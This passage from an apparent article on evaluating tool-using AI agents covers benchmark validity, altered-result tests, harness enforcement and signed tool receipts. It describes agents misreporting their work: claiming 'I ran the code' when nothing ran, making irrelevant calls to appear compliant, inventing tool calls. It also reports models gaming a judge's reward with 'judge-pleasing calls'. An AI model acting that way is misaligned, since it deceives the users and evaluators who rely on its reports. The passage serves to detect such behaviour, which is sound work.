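In AppWorld, the judges saw only a list of calls and seemed to treat longer lists as a sign of success. GPT-4o's AUROC rose from 0.39 to 0.54, still close to guessing, when it was told that read-only calls can't complete a task that requires a change.

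A simple classifier trained on words and word pairs did better, with an AUROC of about 0.83 on new τ²-bench tasks. Advani also reports that when each method flags 10% of runs, the classifier catches 72% of false successes and the best judge 13%. That comparison is unfair to the judge, because the two test sets had very different shares of false successes:

share of false successes = share flagged × share of flags that are right ÷ share caught

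```
classifier:   10% × 50% ÷ 72% ≈ 7%
judge:        10% × 58% ÷ 13% ≈ 45%
```

If 45% of the runs are false successes, even a perfect judge that flags 10% of the runs can catch only about 22% of the false successes. The AUROC comparison doesn't have this problem, although all the judges were much less capable than the leading models of December 2026.

Both halves of the study support grading the final state instead of the agent's report. *HANDBOOK.md* (2026), a benchmark in which agents must follow long workplace manuals, similarly found that the agent's own report was the least reliable part of the record. These findings don't settle whether to grade the steps the agent took as well, because τ²-bench's ordinary outcome score had already marked all its false successes as failures.

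### Three claims a benchmark can make

A benchmark's designers might claim that a high score means an agent solves the task, can use the tool, or follows the instruction. Suppose the factoring agent has to call `run_python` every time. In 100 runs, it makes the call 60 times and takes the right answer from the result in 57 of them. It skips the call in the other 40 runs but still gets 30 answers right.

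| Claim | Score that supports it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| It solves the task | correct answers in all runs | 87% |
| It can use the tool | correct answers taken from the tool's result, in runs with a call | 95% |
| It follows the instruction | runs with the required call, whether or not the answer is right | 60% |

An evaluator who reports only the 87% can't claim that the agent uses the tool well or follows instructions. A stricter score, which counts a correct answer only if the agent made the required call, is 57%. This score is useful to a developer who needs both the correct answer and the call, but a low value doesn't show which one is missing.

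The agent chose when to call the tool, so tasks that can't be solved without it, such as those *ToolGate* selects, are better evidence of tool use than the 95% figure. To check whether the agent followed the instruction, the evaluator has to read the trace. Labels like those in *ToolFailBench* can separate skipped calls from ignored results.

*The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) describes two ways a test can lose validity: leaving out part of the ability it is meant to measure, and letting irrelevant factors affect the score. A final-answer score has the second problem when used as a test of tool use, because a model can raise its score by answering from memory. Giving zero for a correct answer reached without a tool call creates the same problem in a test of problem solving, because the score then depends partly on whether the model obeyed the instruction to make the call.

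An agent can follow rules well and still be poor at solving tasks. On *CRM-Agent-Bench* (2026), a test of agents in business software, Nemotron Super 3 120B had the best record of avoiding forbidden actions and changes, at 95.2% of the tasks that had such rules, but ranked only 14th of 16 overall. An agent that does very little can easily avoid forbidden actions, so a high compliance score of this kind is weak evidence that the agent is useful.

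A tool requirement affects all three claims. The first becomes a claim about solving the task when told to use a tool, and the score may rise or fall. The second, about tool use, becomes easier to measure because more runs contain a call, but the test no longer shows whether the agent knows when to call. Anthropic's tests of web search in Claude therefore included both questions that needed a search, such as the weather, and questions that didn't, such as who founded Apple. The third claim can be tested only with a requirement, because otherwise the agent has no instruction to follow.

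### Comparing models run under different prompts

If one model scores 80% with a tool requirement and another scores 75% without one, the difference could come from the models or from the prompts. On the three-step tasks in *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools*, Qwen3-4B led Llama-3.3-70B by almost 20 points under the default prompt but fell slightly behind when tool use was mandatory.

Changes to the harness can matter as much. Reddy and colleagues added software checks that blocked certain forbidden changes before the airline's tools could execute them. GPT-4o-mini's success rate rose from 29.6% to 42.0%, and a repeat with new random seeds gave almost the same gain. GPT-5.2's rose from 61.2% to 71.6% in a single experiment. Reddy and colleagues warn against comparing these scores with a public leaderboard, because the modified harness is part of what they measured. Anthropic says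 more generally that a test of an agent evaluates the model and its harness together. In its example, Opus 4.5's score on CORE-Bench rose from 42% to 95% after researchers fixed problems with the tasks and grading and used a less restrictive harness.

Using the same prompt for every model removes one difference, but it can still favor models that respond well to that wording. A fairer comparison would test every model with and without the requirement, using several wordings, and report the two scores separately. This would show how much each model gains from the requirement. A ranking that holds under both conditions would also be more convincing than one that holds under only one.

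Forcing tool calls through the API complicates a comparison between GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2, because Claude doesn't support forced calls and has to be told in the prompt to use the tool. If Claude skips some calls, its score includes a failure that the API setting prevented for GPT-6 Astra on the forced turn. To compare how well the two models use the tool, the evaluator could state the requirement in both models' prompts and report skipped calls separately.

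## How to check that a required call was made and used

An evaluator can check in five ways whether the factoring agent used its code runner. The first four checks concern a single run and are ordered from the weakest evidence to the strongest. For the fifth, the evaluator repeats the same items without the tool to see whether a correct answer is evidence of tool use at all.

| Check | What it catches | What it misses |
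|---|---|---|
| 1. The harness's log contains an executed call | Tool skips, including replies that say "I ran the code" when nothing ran | Calls that have nothing to do with the question |
| 2. The call went to the right tool with relevant arguments | Perfunctory calls, such as a program that adds 2 and 2 | Results that the model ignored |
| 3. The answer matches the returned value | Most ignored results | Answers that the model already had and that happen to agree with the tool |
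| 4. The answer changes when the harness changes the returned value | Answers that did not depend on the result | The difference between ignoring a result and rightly rejecting a false one |
| 5. The model fails the same item without the tool | Items on which a correct answer says little about tool use | Whether the model used the tool in a particular run |

### The five checks on the factoring task

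Suppose the agent has to factor 6,340,427 with `run_python`, and the evaluator finds these five runs:

| What the model ran | Output | Answer | Call in log | Relevant call | Answer matches output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing, but it wrote "I ran the code" | none | 1867 × 3401 | no | no | no |
| `print(2 + 2)` | 4 | 1867 × 3401 | yes | no | no |
| `print(1867, 3401)` | 1867 3401 | 1867 × 3401 | yes | no | yes |
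| A search for divisors | 1861, 3407 | 1867 × 3401 | yes | yes | no |
| A search for divisors | 1861, 3407 | 1861 × 3407 | yes | yes | yes |

For the first check, the log has to show how each call ended. *Epistemic Guard* (Maxwell, 2026) describes software that sits between an agent and its tools and records whether each call succeeded, returned an error, was rejected by the server before running, or was interrupted by a server crash. Only a successful call can support a claim that the work was done.

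The model that added 2 and 2 has a successful call in its log. If its guess had been right, an evaluator who checked only the log and the final answer would have concluded that it had used the tool to get its answer. Requiring a minimum number of calls doesn't prevent this mistake. *ToolMisuseBench* (Sigdel and Baral, 2026) combines checks of the final state with minimum counts of calls and of successful calls, and a program that prints 4 would meet both minimums.

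To reject that run, the evaluator has to look at the arguments. Requiring the program to contain the number 6340427 is not enough, because a model could write `n = 6340427; print(1867, 3401)`. It is safer to rerun the model's program with a different number. With 15 in place of 6340427, a real search for divisors prints 3 and 5, while the program above still prints 1867 and 3401.

Comparing the call with one expected call would be too strict, since there are many ways to write a factoring program. Exact matching causes more trouble in tasks with several steps. *Invocation-Level Reliability of Tool-Using Agents* (Noorain, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) points out that once a model leaves the reference path, the expected arguments depend on values it never received, so exact matching marks its later calls wrong even if they are sensible.

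The third check catches a model that found the right factors but reported different ones. It doesn't catch a model that used the call to print its own guess, so it is useful only together with the relevance check.

In the last row, the model may still have recalled the factors of 6,340,427 from training. Running it ten times without the tool can test this. If it never gets the factors right, its correct answer almost certainly came from the search, but if it gets them right nine times, the answer could have come from either the search or recall.

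No-tool runs can also show that a frequently used tool adds little. *Learning to Think with Images Faithfully via Adaptive Data Selection* (2026) tests three models that can zoom in on parts of an image. The models call the tool on more than 94% of questions, but the largest gain over answering without it is 3.0 percentage points on the two benchmarks compared.

### When the harness changes the returned value

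For the fourth check, the harness runs the program but changes the factors in its output from 1861 and 3407 to, say, 1867 and 3401 before the model sees them. If the model answers 1867 × 3401, its answer depended on the tool. If it answers 1861 × 3407, it may have ignored the output, or it may have multiplied the false factors, noticed that the product was wrong and found the right ones another way, which is what a user would want. Factoring is a poor task for this check because a false result is easy to detect.

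Yang, Song and colleagues (2026) ran altered-result tests on 14 models in *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*. In one test, the models evaluated arithmetic expressions with a code runner, and the harness multiplied or divided every printed number by a factor between 1.01 and 2, reversing the sign in half of the problems. In another, the harness put plausible wrong answers into web search results. The table shows how often three of the models answered with the false value.

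| Model | Arithmetic right without the tool | Adopted false code output | Adopted false search result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Muse Glimmer-30B | 93.0% | 4.9% | 67.7% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 94.0% | 8.3% | 41.1% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 93.6% | 60.4% | 83.4% |

The 4.9% adoption rate doesn't show whether Muse ignored the code runner's output or rejected it after comparing it with its own result. The second is possible because Muse can do most of the arithmetic itself. GPT-5.4-nano is about as good at the arithmetic, but it still gave the false value in most runs.

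The easiest way to reduce the ambiguity is to use items that the model fails without the tool. The model then can't reject a false value from memory, although it may still notice an impossible one. Yang and colleagues also measured how often the tool displaced an answer that the model could produce by itself. This override rate covers only items that the model got right in at least two of three attempts without the tool, and it averaged 33.5% for code and 56.4% for search.

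An evaluator can also swap one correct tool result for another. The number 1,113,121 is 101 × 103 × 107, so a request for any two factors greater than 1 whose product is that number has several correct answers, including 101 × 11,021 and 103 × 10,807. If the harness varies which of these pairs it returns, a model that uses the tool should report the pair it received, since both are correct and there is no reason to reject either.

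Scoring can record more than whether the answer changed. *Counterfactual Evaluation Reveals Hidden Capability Profiles in Clinical LLMs and Agents* (2026) describes a method that sets the expected change before the test and gives 0 for no change, 0.5 if the model acknowledges the new information but doesn't act on it, and 1 for the correct update. In a test where the tool returns false results, the evaluator could separately count models that repeat the false value, reject it with a warning, call the tool again, or give another answer without comment.

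Doubts in the model's reasoning shouldn't count as rejecting a tool result. When Qwen3-235B with thinking adopted false code output, it mentioned a conflict in its reasoning in 96.0% of those runs and the correct value in 64.2%. Across the 14 models, only 4.2% of the final answers that adopted a false search or code result included a warning.

The plausibility of the false value also affects the result. On average, models adopted plausible wrong search results in 68.0% of runs but unrelated ones, such as "11" as the name of Germany's chancellor, in only 12.6%. An evaluator who tested only with unrelated values could conclude that the models made little use of search results.

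### Measuring one result's effect

Altering every result in a run can change how the model behaves afterward. *The Illusion of Visual Tool-Use* (Wang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) tested models that zoom in on images, replacing each requested close-up with one from elsewhere in the same image. DeepEyes scored 83.3% with the real close-ups and 83.8% with the wrong ones, so the real close-ups seem to have contributed nothing. Mini-o3 fell from 87.8% to 23.6%, but it often detected that the image was wrong and requested another, and it used up all its calls in 84.8% of its runs. Running out of calls therefore caused part of the fall, though Wang and colleagues still found a large drop when they made the models answer at the limit.

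To isolate a single result, they replaced only that one and kept everything before it the same. At each point they measured how strongly the model favored the right option:

gap = probability of the right option − probability of the strongest wrong option

contribution of the result = gap after the real result − gap after the substitute

For DeepEyes, the gap rose by 0.412 on average after a real close-up and by 0.359 after an irrelevant one. Most of the increase therefore came with the call, regardless of what it returned, and the content of the image contributed only 0.053.

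A low contribution can also mean that the model was already confident in its answer. In 64% of Qwen3-VL-8B's calls, the gap was above 0.95 before the call, and those results contributed almost nothing. In its other calls, the average contribution was 0.55. Measuring contribution requires the model's token probabilities, which are unavailable for many proprietary models. An evaluator can instead alter the tool results for any model whose harness they control.

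A model that normally uses its tool results may still give the same answer when one is hidden or removed. *CodeV* (2025) reports that hiding or removing the returned images changed 8–10% of its model's final answers, compared with 1–5% for two other models. Without an image, the model often reached the same answer by reasoning in text instead. The share of changed answers therefore understates how much the model normally uses the images.

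### Why runs with and without a call differ

Because the model chooses when to call a tool, comparing runs with and without a call doesn't measure the tool's benefit. For example, in *OpenVLHarness*, Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2026) ran each model on the same questions with and without a harness that provides nine tools for working with images and searching the web. The first row below shows their results for the questions on which GPT-6 Luna used image search. The second row is calculated by subtraction from their totals.

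| Questions | Number | Score without tools | Score with tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Luna used image search | 2,604 | 34.6% | 61.4% |
| Luna did not | 23,622 | 60.4% | 68.4% |

The paired comparison shows that Luna used image search on much harder questions and that its score on them rose by almost 27 points. The runs with tools, taken alone, might suggest that searching lowers the score by 7 points, because Luna scored 61.4% when it used image search and 68.4% when it did not.

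Zhou and colleagues call such results "correlational rather than causal". Luna chose which questions to use image search on, and it also had the other eight tools on those questions. The gain therefore doesn't show how much image search alone contributed, or what would happen if a prompt required it on every question.

The reported control for each tool is the change on questions where the model did not use it. When the model uses a tool often, the control contains only a few, unusual questions. The control for Luna's image search is +2.8 points, but the reported totals imply about +8 for all questions without a search, so the control presumably covers a narrower set.

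Another of their controls is more convincing. Having the tools should make no difference on questions where the model made no call. Across five models, scores on those questions changed by between −1.8 and +1.8 points, so the longer prompt explains little of the overall gain. GPT-6 Astra's +1.8 comes from only 614 questions.

Pairing also separates the 2,336 answers that GPT-6 Astra corrected with tools from the 700 that it had got right only without them.

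To measure the effect of a tool requirement, an evaluator can assign prompts at random. Suppose half of the factoring runs get the requirement and half don't:

| Prompt | Runs with a call | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| With the requirement | 90% | 80% |
| Without it | 50% | 70% |

The requirement was randomly assigned to runs, so the 10-point difference is the effect of requiring a call, apart from random error. The effect of making a call is different, because the requirement added a call in only 40% of runs. If the whole improvement came from those calls, they raised accuracy by 10 ÷ 0.40 = 25 points in those runs.

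That last step assumes that the instruction affects answers only through calls and never stops the model from making a call it would otherwise have made. Both assumptions can fail. The first failed in the When2Tool tests, where the instruction changed Llama-3.3-70B's accuracy even when the model made no calls.

### Enforcing the call during a run

A harness can apply the first check while the agent is still working:

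```
ask the model, with tool_choice "auto"
if the log has no successful run_python call:
    ask again, with tool_choice set to run_python
    execute the call and return the result
    ask for the answer, with tool_choice "auto"
```

OpenAI's API has no setting that requires one named tool and also lets the model call others in the same turn. A reply in *Feature request*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, recommends requiring the model to call at least one tool, checking whether it called the right one, and forcing that tool in a second request if it didn't. For models that reject forced calls, such as Claude Fable 5.2, the harness can only refuse the answer and ask again.

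Requiring a call prevents the model from answering without one, but a call unrelated to the question, such as `print(2 + 2)`, would still pass. To catch such calls, the harness needs a rule about the arguments or the result.

*Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents Agent-C, a system that enforces rules about what must be true before an agent makes a tool call. For example, before the agent can open a customer's order, it must have looked up the customer successfully, and the order must belong to that customer. Agent-C checks each proposed call against the rules before running it. If the call would break a rule, the model has to produce a different call.

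A rule for the factoring agent, adapted from their notation, might look like this:

```
before(
  submit_answer(p, q), True,
  r: run_python(code=.*),
  contains(output(r), p) && contains(output(r), q)
)
```

The agent has to answer through a `submit_answer` tool because the rules apply only to tool calls. After `print(2 + 2)`, the software blocks 1867 and 3401 because the output, 4, doesn't contain them. It would accept them after `print(1867, 3401)`. For factoring, the developer could also require that p × q equal 6,340,427, but most tasks have no such easy test of the answer.

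A `before` rule is also satisfied if the agent never answers. Another form, `Seq`, requires both calls, but it can't refer to what the earlier call returned.

On the customer-service tasks of τ-bench, Agent-C raised compliance from 77.4% to 100% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and from 83.7% to 100% for GPT-5. The share of tasks completed within the rules also rose, by 3.4 and 4.5 points respectively. The 100% covers only the rules the developers wrote, so a missing or badly written rule would not lower it.

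In *When May an Agent Stop?*, Liu (2026) applies the check to the final answer instead. The agent must cite a recorded result for every required claim. Software checks that the result exists and that the call succeeded and concerned the right subject and dates. It also recalculates the claimed value. The factoring agent could cite the output that contains 1861 and 3407. The agent that added 2 and 2 would have nothing to cite for its factors, so it would have to continue.

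Liu tested this on synthetic tasks with Gemini 2.5 Flash. When agents started from an incomplete state, none of 66 runs ended with an unsupported answer, compared with 40 of 66 under an existing controller. The agents also completed slightly more tasks with supported answers, 97 of 132 compared with 92. The extra checking added about 0.9 turns and a quarter of a cent per run.

### Signed execution records

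All of these checks rely on the log, so it matters who could have changed it. *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (Basu, 2026) proposes that the software that runs the tool sign a receipt for each call, using a key that the model doesn't have. The receipt contains the tool's name, the time, selected facts from the result, and hashes of the arguments and the output. A hash is a short code that changes if the data changes. Other software then compares the claims in the model's answer with the receipts.

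In 1,800 constructed scenarios, this method caught 94.2% of invented tool calls and 87.6% of misstated counts, and it raised a false alarm on 4% of the clean cases. Basu inserted the errors, so the rates may differ for errors that models make themselves.

A receipt can be valid even if the call, such as `print(2 + 2)`, is irrelevant to the question. A hash doesn't reveal the program, so judging relevance also requires the original arguments. A signature also doesn't show that the tool's data were correct. Maxwell adds that the record is complete only if every call passes through the recording software. An agent with direct command-line access could do work that leaves no receipt.

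An operator who holds the signing key could still sign a false record. *Notarized Agents* (2026) proposes that the service receiving the call sign the receipt instead. It also describes several existing formats, including a draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force.

Major providers offer less than this. According to *Beyond Training* (2026), AWS logs activity on Bedrock but doesn't sign individual calls, and OpenAI checks the structure of calls without signing them. Anthropic signs Claude's thinking so that its own API can recognize it later, but an outside evaluator can't use that signature to verify a tool call.

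### Rule-based checks and language-model judges

An evaluator can apply the checks with fixed rules or ask a language model to judge the trace. In three comparisons, the rules did better:

| Study | Measure | Rules | Language-model judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu | Faulty endings approved, out of 288 | 0 | 56 |
| Liu | Sound endings refused, out of 36 | 0 | 18 |
| Maxwell | Correct verdicts on 250 traces | 93.2% | 86.4–86.8% |
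| Kamath and colleagues | Compliance of open-weight agents | 82.3% (AgentSpec), 100% (Agent-C) | 73.8% (DynaGuard) |

These results favor rules partly because of the test design. Liu designed the faults to exercise known requirements, the kind that rules check. The judges were also fairly weak. Maxwell's had 12 to 14 billion parameters and DynaGuard has 8 billion, so the results are little evidence of how well a leading model of December 2026 would judge.

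Maxwell's system combines a small language model, which finds sentences that claim a completed action, with rules that match those sentences to the receipts. On 60 live traces, it caught 25 of 26 unsupported claims, but blocking every answer it flagged would also have rejected 13 of the 34 sound ones.

Rules work better for questions with an exact answer, such as whether a call succeeded, whether it came before another call, and whether a number matches. They work less well on free text. In *ToolFailBench*, rules rejected correct values that were worded unexpectedly. Yang and colleagues used a rule to grade arithmetic and a judge to grade search answers, and the judge agreed with most human graders in 98.5% of 200 cases.

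A judge can also help decide whether a search query or program was relevant, but it needs to see the trace, and a person needs to check a sample of its decisions. Advani's judges often missed false successes even when they had transcripts. Some of these decisions are hard for any grader. In *ToolGate*, which studies a filter that blocks calls, annotators disagreed in 35% of cases on whether a tool's output was correct or could be verified.

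A judge becomes less reliable if developers train the model to satisfy it. *FaithEyes* (2026) describes training that rewards a model for calls a judge considers helpful. Accuracy was highest when this reward had a weight of 0.2 and fell at higher weights, because the model gave up correct answers for "judge-pleasing calls". An evaluator should therefore avoid using the judge that supplied the training reward.

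### What a benchmark report should disclose

Readers can't interpret a difference between two scores unless they know the harness and the number of runs. *MultiVerse* (2026) compares results from a bare harness with those from four harnesses that ordinary users work with. In 14,102 comparisons, the agent succeeded under one harness and failed under the other. These disagreements split almost evenly between the two directions, 7,037 to 7,065, so nearly all of them cancel out in the averages. Some of the disagreement is ordinary variation between runs, which only repeated runs can measure.

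A report on a benchmark with a tool requirement should include:

- the exact model, its reasoning setting and the date of the runs;
- the harness and its version, the call format, and any limits on calls, tokens or time;
- the full prompt, including the tool descriptions and the wording of the requirement, and the `tool_choice` setting on each turn;
- what the harness did when the model skipped a call, and how often this happened;
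- the number of runs per item, the spread between them, and the random seeds where the software uses them;
- the shares of runs with no executed call, with only failed calls and with only irrelevant calls, separately for right and wrong answers;
- the no-tool score on the same items at the same reasoning setting, with the number of answers that the tools corrected and the number that they spoiled;
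- for altered results, how the evaluator chose the false values and how the scoring treated warnings, rejections and repeated calls;
- the grading rules, or the judge's model and prompt, with its rate of agreement with human graders;
- the traces.

Some of this is already common. Sigdel and Baral publish fixed limits and seeds, and their software saves a trace of each task, so others can replay the same faults. Zhou and colleagues report that GPT-6 Astra made no call on 2.6% of questions, and that 0.17% of its calls failed and 0.01% exactly repeated an earlier call. Those figures don't show how many calls were relevant, but with the traces, another evaluator could check that without paying for the runs again.
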